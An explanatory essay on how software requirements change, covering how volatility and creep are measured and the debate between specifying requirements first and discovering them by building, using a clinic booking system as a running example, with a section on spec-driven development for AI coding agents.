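# Changing and emergent requirements in software projects: the evidence, and what it predicts for work delegated to AI agents

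## What requirements are and how their change is measured

A software requirement is a documented statement of what a software system must do. Before programmers build a large system, someone usually writes down its requirements, and the people paying for the system agree to them. The requirements rarely stay the same. Users ask for more, managers cut features to save money, laws change, programmers find gaps, and the finished software does things that nobody wrote down at the start. People who work in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding, recording and managing requirements, disagree about whether such change is a failure or a normal part of making software. The question now also applies to work that people give to AI systems instead of human programmers.

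### Needs, requirements and the baseline

Suppose a small clinic wants software for booking appointments. Patients forget to turn up, leaving doctors idle, so the clinic needs fewer missed appointments. The manager and a software analyst write that the system shall email every patient a reminder 24 hours before the appointment. That sentence is a requirement, and the need behind it is fewer missed appointments. Programmers can fulfil the requirement exactly without reducing missed appointments, for instance if most of the clinic's patients are over seventy and rarely open their email.

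In ordinary usage, "requirement" can mean either a need or the written description of what a system should do. Glinz's lecture slides, *Requirements Engineering I*, give the word three meanings: a need perceived by a stakeholder (anyone with an interest in the system), a capability or property that the system shall have, and a documented representation of either. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) uses "requirement" only for a documented, externally observable characteristic of a desired system, and "need" for what users, customers or the market actually need. This second usage is better for studying change because it allows for differences that develop between needs and documented requirements.

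Davis and colleagues distinguish three things that can change. The need can change, as when the health ministry orders clinics to let parents book for their children. People's perception of the need can change, as when a receptionist tries an early version of the booking screen and notices that she cannot tell which doctors speak Polish, although patients have been asking her that for years. The document can also change, with or without a good reason. For example, a manager may add an animated logo just because it looks appealing. Only the document is fully under the project's control. The project team cannot slow down the health ministry, and it could stop the receptionist from noticing such problems only by not letting her try the screen, which Davis and colleagues call folly.

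A specification is an organised collection of requirements. Suppose the clinic's contains 100. Once the manager and the developers have agreed on it, those 100 become the baseline, the set against which they count every later change. The *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines a baseline as stable and "change-controlled". Anyone who wants to change it must file a change request with arguments for the change. On larger projects, a change control board, a committee of client and supplier representatives, accepts or rejects the request.

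*Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) describes how a company, given the pseudonym Global Development Systems, handled change requests. An engineer who wanted a change filled in a form meant for a description of the change, the reasons for it and its likely effects. The project manager checked the form and emailed it to reviewers. If they approved, the manager assigned engineers to make the change, and somebody then verified that they had made it correctly. Researchers can also use such forms as data, though the forms at this company contained little about why anyone had wanted the change.

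### Volatility and creep

Both of these groups of researchers define requirements volatility by the same ratio, taken over a given period such as a month or a project phase:

volatility = (requirements added + requirements deleted + requirements modified) ÷ total number of requirements

Suppose that in the four months after the clinic's baseline of 100 requirements, the manager and the developers add 6, delete 2 and modify 4. Volatility over that period is (6 + 2 + 4) ÷ 100, or 12%. Requirements creep is the net growth in what the software has to do. The clinic began with 100 requirements and now has 104, so creep is 4%. Authors usually quote creep as a monthly average, which here is 1%.

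Both figures are correct. One researcher could report 12% and another 4% for the same clinic and the same twelve changes, and a reader who does not check the definitions will think they disagree. NASA's handbook for software engineers lists another measure, the percentage of baseline requirements that remain unchanged. For the clinic this is 94%, since the six additions were never in the baseline.

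Authors define "creep" differently. Davis and colleagues quote one definition, "frequent changes in requirements", that is close to volatility, and another that covers alterations as well as extensions. *COSYSMO Requirements Volatility Workshop* (Valerdi and Peña, 2010) defines creep as an increase in the scope or number of requirements, and uses "churn" for frequent reworking that need not add requirements.

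Counting requirements ignores differences in their size: one may be for a new button and the next for a link to the national health insurer. Function points partly correct for this. A function point is a unit of software size based on what the user can do with the software, not on lines of code, and Hammond (2023) stresses that the measure does not depend on the technology used. Jones (2023), in *Conflict and Litigation Between Clients and Developers*, derives the count from five attributes: inputs, outputs, inquiries, logical files (the stored data) and interfaces to other systems. For the clinic, these would include the form in which a patient enters a booking, the doctor's printed list for the day, a search for free slots, the patient register and the link to the insurer.

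Jones, a consultant, measures requirements creep by counting function points when the requirements are complete and again when customers get the software. A rise from 1,000 to 1,120 function points over twelve months is a creep of 12%, or 1% a month.

Measured in function points, the clinic's creep may be very different from 4%. If the original 100 requirements came to 400 function points, the six additions added 50, and the two deletions removed 10, then creep is 10%. The four modifications may not be counted at all. Jones gives the example of redesigning a report's format without adding any fields, which takes programming work but doesn't change the function-point total. He too calls this churn, and he estimates that several recent breach-of-contract lawsuits involved about twice as much churn as creep. A creep figure in function points can therefore leave out most of the change on a project.

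The choice of period and starting point matters just as much. The software release that Nurmuliani and colleagues studied had a volatility of 16.85% in its worst month and, by their calculation, 6% overall, which is close to the monthly average. The eight monthly figures add up to about 41%, but only about 17% if the sum starts two months later, after the busiest round of specification reviews. The formula also counts a rewording the same as a new feature, and most of the modifications in this release were rewordings for clarity that did not necessarily alter the meaning.

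Late cuts can make the delivered system smaller than the baseline, even when the requirements have grown. *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (Jones, 2011) gives the example of a large system whose requirements start at 10,000 function points and grow by 2,000. The developers postpone 4,800 to later releases, so customers receive 7,200. The requirements have grown by 20%, but the delivered system is 28% smaller than the baseline. The numbers come from Jones's estimating tool, not from a real project.

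These counts miss changes in need that nobody has written into the document. If the health ministry issues its order and the clinic's manager never hears of it, measured volatility for that month may well be zero, and the requirements will look stable.

### Ways of organising the work

Specification-first development means settling the full requirements before building. The clinic and its developers would finish all 100 requirements, sign them off, and only then design, program and test the system. The best-known form is the waterfall model, which goes through those phases in order. In iterative development, the developers build successive versions and revise the requirements after each one. They might spend the first two weeks building only a calendar, which the receptionists would use for a few days and criticize. The next version might add reminders. Glinz defines agile development in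 the glossary as work in iterations of fixed length, with frequent feedback from stakeholders and a review of the plan after each iteration.

Volatility is hard to compare between these ways of working. The receptionist's wish for a column showing languages is a change to the baseline in a specification-first project, but in an iterative project it may just be the plan for the next fortnight. Whether it counts as a change there depends on where the team set a baseline, if it set one. So a high rate of change in an iterative project is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

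Emergent requirements cannot be in any initial baseline, because nobody could state them at the start and they appear only through design, building or use. Ovaska (2004), in *Measuring Requirement Evolution*, objected that existing measurement approaches assumed everything was visible during early analysis. Quality criteria for requirements have the same limit. Glinz's glossary defines adequacy as how well a requirement expresses the true desires and needs that stakeholders had in mind when they stated it, but nobody has an emergent requirement in mind yet. Some users cannot state what they want but can judge a working example, a condition engineers call IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it".

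A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, that reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a software task. The clinic's manager could describe the booking system to one in a paragraph, look at what it builds, and type a reply. The opening message is then the closest thing to a specification. Nobody has to sign off on a baseline, and the manager's next message may be a change request even though nobody fills in a form.

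### New requests, corrections and the origins of change

User feedback can be a new request or a correction. A new request adds to or changes what the user wants. For example, the manager may ask for text messages as well as emails. A correction, which does not change the requirements, reports that the developers or the agent did not properly do something the user had already requested. For example, the manager may report that reminders go out two hours before the appointment when she had asked for 24.

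In every lawsuit Jones describes where requirements changes were part of the claim, he found that the client and vendor disagreed about whether particular changes belonged to the basic requirements or were new features. He adds that clients often enlarge a requirement more or less unknowingly by "clarifying" it. Suppose the clinic's specification mentions reminders but not cancellations, and patients get reminders for appointments they have cancelled. The manager will reasonably call that a fault, and the developers will just as reasonably call the fix a new feature.

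Project records can also make it hard to tell changes to requirements from other changes. Global Development Systems used the same form for bug reports, changes to requirements and changes to the schedule. Nurmuliani and colleagues found that 42 of 78 change requests concerned requirements, so counting every form as a requirements change would have nearly doubled the total. Five of the 42 contained more than one type of change.

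Requirements changes also differ in origin. A change from learning, like the receptionist's column of languages, results from what people discover while designing, building or trying the software. A change from outside, like the ministry's order, results from events beyond the work, such as a new law, a shift in the market or a new business strategy. Jones (1996), in *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, traced the root cause of volatility to learning, since many applications automate activities that people only partly understand. His 2023 article compares creating requirements to hiking in a fog that gradually lifts.

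Calling a change "learning" leaves open whether the need could have been discovered earlier. The receptionist might have mentioned languages months before if an analyst had interviewed her, or she might not have thought of them until she saw a screen without that information. The change request would look the same in both cases.

### The two positions

Some writers hold that requirements change mainly because they were not specified well. Jones writes that when early analysis was hasty or careless, flawed methods cause the trouble with later changes, even if the vendor blames the client. Others hold that many requirements can only be discovered by building something and looking at it, and Davis and colleagues argue that a project runs at least as much risk when it suppresses changes as when it makes them.

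They part on these questions:

- How much do requirements change during a project?
- Why do they change, and how much of it could somebody have known earlier?
- Does the change cause projects to fail, or does it merely turn up in projects that were in trouble anyway?
- Do projects that build in increments do better than projects that specify first?
- When a coding agent does the work, do users revise their requests in the same way, and how well does the agent cope with a requirement that arrives late?

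## The case for settling requirements before building

People who favour specification-first development usually accept that requirements change, but they believe that many later changes correct mistakes somebody could have avoided on paper, where getting things right is cheapest. People most often cite Royce's 1970 conference paper, *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, as the origin of this view, though the paper is much more cautious than its reputation suggests.

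### Royce's diagrams

Winston Royce had worked for years on software for planning, commanding and analysing spacecraft missions. His first diagram has two boxes, analysis and coding, which he thinks are enough for a small program whose builders will run it themselves. For a large system that goes to a customer, he draws seven, each leading down to the next: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Other people later called this second diagram the waterfall, a word Royce does not use.

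In the next diagram, Royce adds arrows pointing back up, in the hope that a problem in one step will send the team back only to the step before, so that most of the earlier work survives. He writes that he believes in the concept, but that carrying it out as drawn "is risky and invites failure", because testing comes at the end. Engineers could not work out precisely, by analysis alone, how fast a program would run or how much storage it would take, so they first found out in testing. If the program failed those tests, a patch would rarely help. The design would have to change, perhaps so much that it no longer met the requirements, and the project would be back at its beginning with an overrun of up to 100% in time or money.

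Royce nevertheless calls the approach "fundamentally sound" and proposes five additions to it:

- Make a preliminary program design before the analysis, to share out storage and running time early.
- Write far more documentation than programmers would choose to write.
- Build a pilot version first.
- Plan the testing, and give much of it to specialists who did not design the program.
- Get the customer's formal commitment at several points before delivery.

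He is strict about documentation. When he reviewed a project whose documentation was seriously behind, he recommended replacing the project's management and stopping all other work until the documentation caught up.

Royce describes building a pilot version first as doing the job twice. When a program is the first of its kind, he says, the customer should receive the second version built, at least in its critical parts. On a 30-month project, the pilot might take 10 months. It is meant to let the team measure timing and storage instead of guessing at them. This is a narrower purpose than showing users an early version to find out what they want. Royce concedes that some engineering questions cannot be settled on paper, but he does not use the pilot to test whether users' needs can be settled that way.

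Writers disagree about how the simple downward diagram became standard. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (C++ Report, 1999) suggested that some managers ignored Royce's text and used one or two of his illustrations. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* disputes the usual story and calls most opinions on the subject wildly inaccurate. The US government's contract requirements are easier to establish.

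### The sequence in defence contracts

In June 1985 the Department of Defense approved *Defense System Software Development*, better known as DOD-STD-2167, as a standard for all its agencies. The standard required that the contractor "shall implement" a development cycle with six phases: software requirements, preliminary design, detailed design, coding and unit testing, testing of components, and testing of the complete software items. It linked these phases to reviews, audits and baselines, so officials could use documents to follow a contractor's progress.

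*Defense System Software Development* allows several iterations of the development cycle to run at once, each producing a different version of the software. The foreword to the revised standard, the Department of Defense's *DOD-STD-2167A*, says the standard is not intended to specify or discourage any particular method, and gives rapid prototyping as one that a contractor might choose. Despite this flexible wording, critics thought the formal reviews and audits still pushed contractors to design and document the whole system first.

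According to the same foreword, the standard's purpose is to give the government "insight" into the contractor's work. This is a reasonable aim, since a buyer of software that does not exist yet has little to inspect except documents. The department later replaced the standard with *MIL-STD-498*, which it described as more compatible with incremental development.

### What a late error costs

The main economic argument comes from Barry Boehm, an engineer at TRW, the company that first published Royce's paper. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) wrote that the most important message about reliable software is to get the errors out early. His first reason was that errors in requirements and design outnumbered coding errors on large projects in data from TRW and IBM, so people had made most of the mistakes before anyone wrote code. His second was that the cost of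 correcting an error rose steeply the later somebody found it, in data from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs.

In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) explained why this should happen. Changing one sentence in a specification can require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation. Before any of those have been written, only the sentence needs to change.

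The increase is usually given as a hundredfold, but promoters of that figure have qualified it. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) says that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design. Boehm and Basili added "often" partly because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They also noted that good architecture can reduce the ratio considerably, even on large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small modules. The highest published figure McConnell had seen was 50 to 200 times, for requirements defects that reached the field.

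The difference between 5 and 100 can decide whether careful specification pays. Suppose the clinic's specification has four errors, one of them being that it says nothing about reminders for cancelled appointments. A thorough review would take 40 hours and find all four, and each would take an hour to correct in the document, for a total of 44 hours. Without the review, the errors end up in the finished software. At 100 to 1, fixing them there takes 400 hours, and the review would have saved 356. At 5 to 1 it takes 20 hours, so the review would have cost 24 hours more than it saved. The break-even ratio is 11 to 1. (This counts only the staff's working time. If patients stop trusting the reminders in the meantime, that is a cost too.)

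A booking system for a small clinic looks much more like Boehm's small projects than like the command-and-control systems in his data, so the clinic should not plan its work around the hundredfold figure.

### Testing the curve

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, first looked for the evidence behind the curve. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work by him. They found nine sources of evidence from real projects, but repeatedly could not obtain the original data. A 2004 paper had listed nine "studies" of the cost of errors. Menzies and colleagues found real project data behind only one, Boehm's book, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

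They then tested the claim on 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, and for each defect they had recorded the phase in which it arose and the phase in which somebody removed it. To get the time per defect, the researchers divided all the time spent in a review, inspection or test by the number of defects it removed, so the figures include the search as well as the repair. For errors that arose in the requirements phase, the median times were:

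| Where the team removed the error | Median minutes per error |
|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 |
| Design review | 10 |
| Design inspection | 9 |
| Code inspection | 13 |
| Unit test | 10 |
| Integration test | 33 |
| System test | 24 |

The last two figures are higher, but far less than a hundred times higher, and there were no statistically significant differences among the eight. The only one in the whole data set was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The pattern was similar for slower repairs. At the 90th percentile, a requirements error took 42 minutes to fix in requirements review and 126 in system test.

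This result is limited evidence against Boehm's argument. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, personal reviews and inspections by colleagues, which came from the employer of two of the study's authors. Menzies and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for projects run in other ways. A defender of the curve can add that these teams were following Boehm's advice, since they removed 44% of their defects before coding began, and that this may be why the curve flattened.

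The study also has no data from after delivery, the period Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure covers. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older curves had already risen 40-fold or 100-fold before delivery, so a rise of that size should have been visible in their data. This is a good reply for projects of this kind, but it doesn't show what happens after a large system is delivered, and the old figures for such systems still can't be checked.

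Menzies and colleagues also counted only defects, meaning changes needed to make a product correct, and about a quarter of these were simple fixes to documentation. Boehm had labelled his chart more broadly, as the cost to "fix or change" software. If, after the software is finished, the health ministry orders the clinic to let parents book for their children, nobody has made an error, and the 171 projects provide little evidence of what that new request would cost.

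### Projects that took longer over the specification

Some evidence for specifying carefully does not depend on the curve. Daniel Berry, a requirements researcher at the University of Waterloo, collected several cases in a set of lecture slides, *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* (2004). Berry says the waterfall model does not work because requirements always change, but he still thinks it is worth spending a great deal of time on them, even 70% of a project.

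Berry's student Lihua Ou had ten months to build a drawing program for him. She planned two months for the specification, which took the form of a user's manual, and seven for implementation, testing and a reserve. Berry insisted on a manual that convinced him the program already existed, which took 11 versions and nearly five months. The remaining work took about four months, and Ou finished on time, with an unplanned second version for Windows. Testing revealed only two errors in the requirements, both minor. But Ou used earlier prototypes of the program as input, so the case supports Royce's advice to do the job twice at least as well as it supports settling everything on paper.

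Michael Breen helped specify Philips's first separate audio CD recorder for consumers. The software had to be ready in six months, for Christmas, and the company's experts thought this impossible. Breen had the team write the recorder's behaviour as tables that gave, for each state of the machine, what should happen next. An empty cell exposed a case that nobody had considered, and two conflicting entries exposed a contradiction. The team finished the specification and then the software in time. Such a table is very good at finding a missing response to a known event, but it would not have helped the clinic's receptionist discover that she needed a column for languages.

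Berry also reproduces a chart of 25 NASA projects, in which those that spent a larger share of their budget on early study tended to overrun less. He suggests that more study may lower costs, prevent surprises, or make the estimates more accurate. If the last explanation is right, the extra study may not have made the projects any cheaper.

An experiment by Martin and Tsai (1988), which Berry describes, offers evidence both for and against settling requirements before building. A railway traffic controller who had become a programmer wrote a polished ten-page specification and expected reviewers to find one or two errors. Ten teams of four engineers found 92 between them, without building anything, which is a strong argument for reading specifications carefully. However, the average team found only 35.5 of the 92, and the most serious errors were found by the fewest teams.

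### Price, deadline and blame

A supplier cannot sensibly quote a fixed price and a delivery date for something nobody has described, and without a description the client cannot show that the supplier failed to deliver what was agreed. This contractual argument would hold even if errors found late cost no more to fix than errors found early.

Boehm warns project managers about the customer who asks for "a few small capabilities" without changing the budget or schedule. He advises managers to work out how the request will affect the plan and then negotiate a new price and date, instead of simply agreeing. They can negotiate this only if both sides know what the old price covered. He also wants requirements to be testable. A client and a supplier can interpret "real-time response to status queries" differently, so Boehm replaces it with limits of 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds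 for another and 2 minutes for a third.

Royce writes that when a working system breaks down, people always blame the software first, and clear documents are needed to clear it or to assign the blame. He also values written descriptions because they stop a designer from claiming month after month to be 90% finished.

A fixed reference can be abused, though. Berry compares software with house building, where contractors bid low on the basic plan because they expect to overcharge for the changes that the client will inevitably think of later. The lawsuits that Jones studied show that the parties may also sign a specification and still disagree about what it includes. Even a perfectly testable specification records only what they agreed, so the clinic's supplier could meet every requirement and be owed full payment while patients kept missing appointments.

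### Specifications for coding agents

The argument has returned in a new form with coding agents. In vibe coding, a developer describes what they want in a chat and keeps adjusting what the agent produces. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) explains that the intent is lost with the chat session, so colleagues cannot review it and future agents cannot read it. In spec-driven development, the agent instead works from a written specification, usually a plain text file stored alongside the code.

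The best-known tools are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) name four stages: Specify, Plan, Tasks and Implement. For the clinic, the specification might state that patients get a reminder 24 hours before an appointment unless they have cancelled it. The plan would name the database and the email service. The task list would divide the plan into small jobs, and the agent would then write the code. Spec Kit also has a "constitution", a file of standing rules for the whole project. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) lists other similar tools, including Tessl, OpenSpec and the BMAD Method.

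Developers have taken up spec-driven development quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* counted 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects. Almost all of those projects added their first specification file in 2025 or later. The count doesn't measure whether the files help.

The sequence of specify, plan, divide and implement looks a lot like Royce's column of boxes, so the obvious objection is that it brings back the waterfall. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* leaves open whether specifications that agents read avoid the problems of earlier specification-first practice. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) reports a related objection from Böckeler, who surveyed the tools. She compares them with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from detailed models, and observes that an agent's output remains unpredictable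 even when the specification is precise.

Proponents reply that the specification is itself revised as the work goes on, but whether this is true depends on the tool. Böckeler distinguishes three kinds of specification: those developers discard after the first version ("spec-first"), those they keep in step with the code ("spec-anchored"), and those they edit instead of the code ("spec-as-source"). According to *The Spec Growth Engine*, Kiro's specifications disappear once the feature ships, and Spec Kit aims to keep them current but in practice starts a new branch for each change. That paper promotes a competing design, so its verdict on the others needs some caution. If it is right, the proponents are describing a goal more than actual practice. Even so, a specification that covers one feature and lasts a few days is a much smaller commitment than the ones the Department of Defense required.

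Practice is also messier than the four stages suggest. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* summarises a study by Agarwal and colleagues, based on 21 interviews and 266 projects. The study found that specifications mix what people want with details of how to build it, and that developers use the method for only some of their work.

There is little measured evidence from 2026. Taghavi and Bhavani ran a Spec Kit process 128 times on 32 features, with and without extra steps that made the agent check each stage against the existing code. The extra steps raised the quality score, which a language model assigned, by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both versions used specifications, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of having them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month trial of Spec Kit by 14 engineers on three web projects, and states that it was not a controlled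 experiment. Benchmarks that give an agent the full requirements at the start are more direct evidence on whether settling requirements first helps, but they are better discussed with the evidence on late requirements.

None of these papers covers how agents affect Boehm's curve, but his argument probably applies less well to agents than the others do. Late changes were expensive because people had to rework the code, tests and manuals by hand. If an agent can redo that work in an hour, specifying early saves less. An agent that starts a new session without the old chat still needs a written record of what the clinic wanted, and a clinic that pays a supplier who uses agents still needs to know what it is paying for.

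## The case for discovering requirements by building

Engineers who think that many requirements can only be discovered by building give several arguments. The stronger ones, if correct, mean that nobody could write a complete specification in advance, however much time and money they had. Others show only that it would be less expensive to build a version and correct it. For a large system where late errors are very expensive, a complete specification may still be worth paying for, provided it is possible to write one.

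### Implementation choices that change the specification

In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer published *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, a short paper answering researchers who wanted programmers to finish stating what a program should do before deciding how it would do it. Swartout and Balzer gave two reasons why this order doesn't work.

One reason is that the available technology may not be able to deliver what the specification asks for. A stack, for example, is a list from which a program always removes the newest item first. In theory it can grow without limit, but a programmer who stores it in a fixed-size array limits how many items it can hold. The other reason is that an implementation may make possible a feature nobody requested. A programmer who builds an editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine may find that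 it also supports wildcards, and can then add them to the specification.

Their worked example is the controller for a package router. Packages arrive at the top of a network of pipes, where a device reads which bin each one should go to. They slide down the pipes, and a switch at each fork sends them one way or the other. The natural specification is that every package reaches its bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and a switch cannot move while a package is inside it. If one package catches up with another bound for a different bin, the switch cannot turn in time and the one behind goes the wrong way.

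So the specification has to permit some misrouting and state what the controller should do about it, such as reporting where the package ended up. The designers can reduce misrouting by briefly delaying each package's release, and they can skip the delay when consecutive packages are going to the same bin. These rules follow from the choice of pipes, gravity and switches, not from anything the customer wanted, and a router with other machinery would need other rules.

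This is a strong argument against finishing the specification before thinking about the design, but a weaker argument for building. A careful engineer could work out on paper that packages will sometimes bunch up, and add the rule about misrouting before anybody cuts a pipe. This would mean doing much of the design first, which is close to Royce's advice to make a preliminary design before the analysis. The example therefore shows that specifying everything in advance takes a lot of work. The engineer may need a real pipe to find out how often packages will catch up with each other, so on that point the example comes closer to showing that complete advance specification is impossible.

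### Software that changes its own requirements

Lehman (1980) argued in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* that the need for change comes from the way people use computers. He reported that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance, by which he meant every change after the first version. He explained this partly by dividing programs into three types.

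An S-program is a program whose specification completely defines what it must do. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) gives the example of a program that finds the lowest common multiple of two integers. For 4 and 6 the answer is 12, regardless of users' opinions or changes in the law. Programmers may later make the program faster or clearer, but the same inputs must always give the same outputs.

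A P-program solves a problem that people can state precisely but can solve only approximately. In chess, for example, the rules are complete and even the best move has an exact definition, since a program could in principle follow every possible game from the current position to its end. There are far too many games for that, so a real chess program takes shortcuts, and its owner judges it by how well it plays. If it keeps losing, the programmer changes it, although the problem is the same.

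An E-program mechanises a human or social activity, as business software and stock-trading systems do. Lehman says such a program becomes "a part of the world it models". Berry gives the example of a bank that automates its work, discovers that it can handle more customers, and advertises to attract them. Once they come, the bank has more business than its staff could manage without the system, so it cannot go back to working by hand, and the system has to meet requirements that its own success created.

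The clinic's booking system is an E-program too. Suppose patients could once book only by phone during office hours, and can now book online at any hour. Some start reserving two slots and deciding later which to keep, so the clinic needs a rule against double booking. Interviews held before the software existed could not have uncovered this habit, because patients had not yet developed it.

This argument comes closest to proving that requirements cannot be completely specified before building. There was no fact for the analysts to find, so they were not careless. They could still have guessed, since a bank can forecast what lower costs will do to demand, and the clinic's manager could have called another clinic that already had online booking. But a forecast will miss some of what users do, so it is not a complete specification.

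Lehman's argument applies mainly to change after the first release, because patients cannot change their habits in response to software they have never used. A team could in principle specify the whole first release in advance. People who cite the argument in favour of iterative development tend to overlook this limit. The argument does give a good reason to release early.

Lehman still saw a use for specification in such systems. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (Colyer, 2020), a summary of Lehman's paper of the same title, highlights his claim that developers can always keep dividing an E-program until every part is small enough to be an S-program. In the clinic's system, one such part subtracts 24 hours from the time of an appointment. A programmer can specify it exactly and prove it correct, but only patients' behaviour will settle whether reminders should go out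 24 hours ahead.

Lehman went on to propose general laws of software evolution. A reader commenting on Colyer's summary objects that the laws were based on too little data to be taken seriously today. The division into types, which is the relevant part here, does not depend on those data.

### Tidy documents from untidy projects

In 1986, Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, gave seven reasons why no team ever derives its software step by step from a statement of requirements:

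- The people who commission a system do not know exactly what they want and cannot tell the developers everything they know.
- Developers learn many of the facts they need only during implementation, and some of these facts invalidate the design.
- Even with every fact in hand, people cannot take in all the details at once.
- All but the most trivial projects change for external reasons.
- People make mistakes.
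- Designers arrive with favourite ideas from earlier projects.
- Saving money often means reusing software that somebody wrote for a different purpose.

Uncertain clients and external events change the requirements directly. Most of the other reasons would spoil an orderly design even if the requirements were perfect.

Parnas and Clements recommend that developers fake the rational process. The team should try to work in the ideal order, starting with a requirements document, and should produce all the documents the ideal process would have produced. Where information is missing, the team should mark the gap in the document and design the software on the assumption that this part is likely to change. When something does change, the team rewrites every affected document as if the new version had been the plan all along. Parnas and Clements compare this to how mathematicians publish proofs.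 The first proof is often tortuous, and mathematicians publish a simpler one found later because readers want to understand the theorem, not how it was discovered.

Their claim that no system has ever been developed in the rational way is very broad, and they offer no survey to support it, only the remark that every careful thinker knows it. If they are right, a perfectly orderly process is impossible, but a good requirements document may still be possible. They wrote one themselves for the software of the A-7E aircraft, and testers were still using it to choose their tests years after the software went into service.

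If a team follows their advice well, the final specification will look as though it came first. A researcher who sees only that document will find no changes in requirements, even if the team changed its mind every week. So a neat specification in a company's archive is poor evidence that the company settled its requirements before building.

### Clients who have to see it first

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist known for his writing on why large software projects run late, argues in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that the hardest part of building a system is deciding precisely what to build. He writes that "the client does not know what he wants" and has almost never thought about the problem in the detail a specification needs. Even the simplest instruction, to make the new system work like the old manual one, turns out to be wrong, because nobody ever wants exactly that. Brooks adds that software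 acts and moves, and that people find it hard to imagine how something will behave from a description.

He concludes that it is "really impossible" for a client, even one working with a software engineer, to specify a modern product completely, precisely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore wants developers to build prototypes, by which he means programs that perform the main functions of the intended system but may be slow or fail on invalid input, and need not handle exceptional cases. The clinic's receptionist could make a booking with a prototype, but it might crash if she typed 31 February.

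Brooks uses the word "impossible", but he proves less than it suggests. A specification with a single gap is incomplete, so his claim would be true whether a document captured 99% of what the client wanted or only half. Only the first document would be a sensible basis for a fixed-price contract, and Brooks doesn't estimate how much is usually missing. His prototypes also leave out the exceptional cases, which Michael Breen's tables for the Philips CD recorder were good for finding on paper.

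Brooks had some experience to support his view, but no controlled comparison. Following a proposal by Harlan Mills, he had students in his laboratory course "grow" programs instead of building them. They first got a program running that only called dummy parts, then replaced the dummies one by one. Brooks found that teams could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build. He thought morale was one reason, since enthusiasm jumped when even a rectangle appeared on the screen.

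Barry Boehm, whose data on late errors had strongly supported the opposing case, gave the clients' problem its usual name, IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"). The abstract of *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) describes "the good old days", when requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming, and had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. Boehm thought three developments had unsettled this "airtight" approach: IKIWISI, the spread of commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS), and the increasing speed of change in information technology.

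IKIWISI depends on the difference between recognising something and describing it. The clinic's receptionist, for instance, did not notice that the column of languages was missing until she had a screen in front of her. A user in her position cannot state the requirement in advance, even when asked.

However, she needs only an example, which doesn't have to be the finished system or even a working program. A sketch of the screen on paper might have been enough, or an afternoon at another clinic. IKIWISI is a good argument for showing people things early, but it justifies building only when nothing that takes less work will prompt the same reaction. A drawing would probably reveal a missing column, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a calendar becomes irritating on the fortieth booking of the day.

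### Off-the-shelf software and rapid change

An organisation that buys part of its system off the shelf has to adjust its requirements to what the available products can do. Slides by USC-CSE (2005), Boehm's research centre at the University of Southern California, describe this as a reversal of the earlier practice, in which requirements determined a system's capabilities. The buyer also has no control over how the product evolves.

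Brooks had already explained why cheaper computers led companies to adapt to packaged software. In 1960 a company that spent two million dollars on a computer could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program written around its own procedures. By the 1980s a company with a $50,000 machine could not, so it bought a package and changed its payroll procedure to fit. Similarly, if the clinic wants ten-minute appointments but the best calendar on the market offers only fifteen-minute ones, the manager may well accept fifteen minutes.

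This is weak evidence of impossibility. The manager could study the available calendars first and then write requirements that one of them meets. This takes time, and it means that part of the design (which product to buy) comes before the requirements. The only things the manager could not find out in advance are the vendor's future decisions, such as dropping the link to the national health insurer from the next version of the calendar.

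Rapid change from outside a project, such as a new law, is a reason to keep projects short and make software easy to alter. It does not support the claim that people discover requirements by building, although advocates of iterative development often present the two together. Nobody in 2026 can specify what a law passed in 2028 will require, so a specification meant to last that long cannot be complete, but building a prototype will not reveal those requirements either.

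Boehm's alternative is clearest in a research report of the same year, *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000). In a paper included in the report, Boehm, Paul Gruenbacher and Robert Briggs begin by denying that any complete set of requirements is "waiting to be discovered". Users, customers, managers and developers instead bring vague and inconsistent wishes, and the requirements emerge as they negotiate. Each of them enters "win conditions", the results that would make the project a success for that person, into a software tool called WinWin, which helps them find conflicts, list options and record agreements. At the clinic, the doctors might want long appointments and the manager short queues, so there is no correct appointment length for an analyst to find until they agree on one.

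If requirements come from bargaining, an analyst can't write them until the bargaining is over. But the parties can finish bargaining before anyone writes code, so this argument also doesn't show that they have to build something first.

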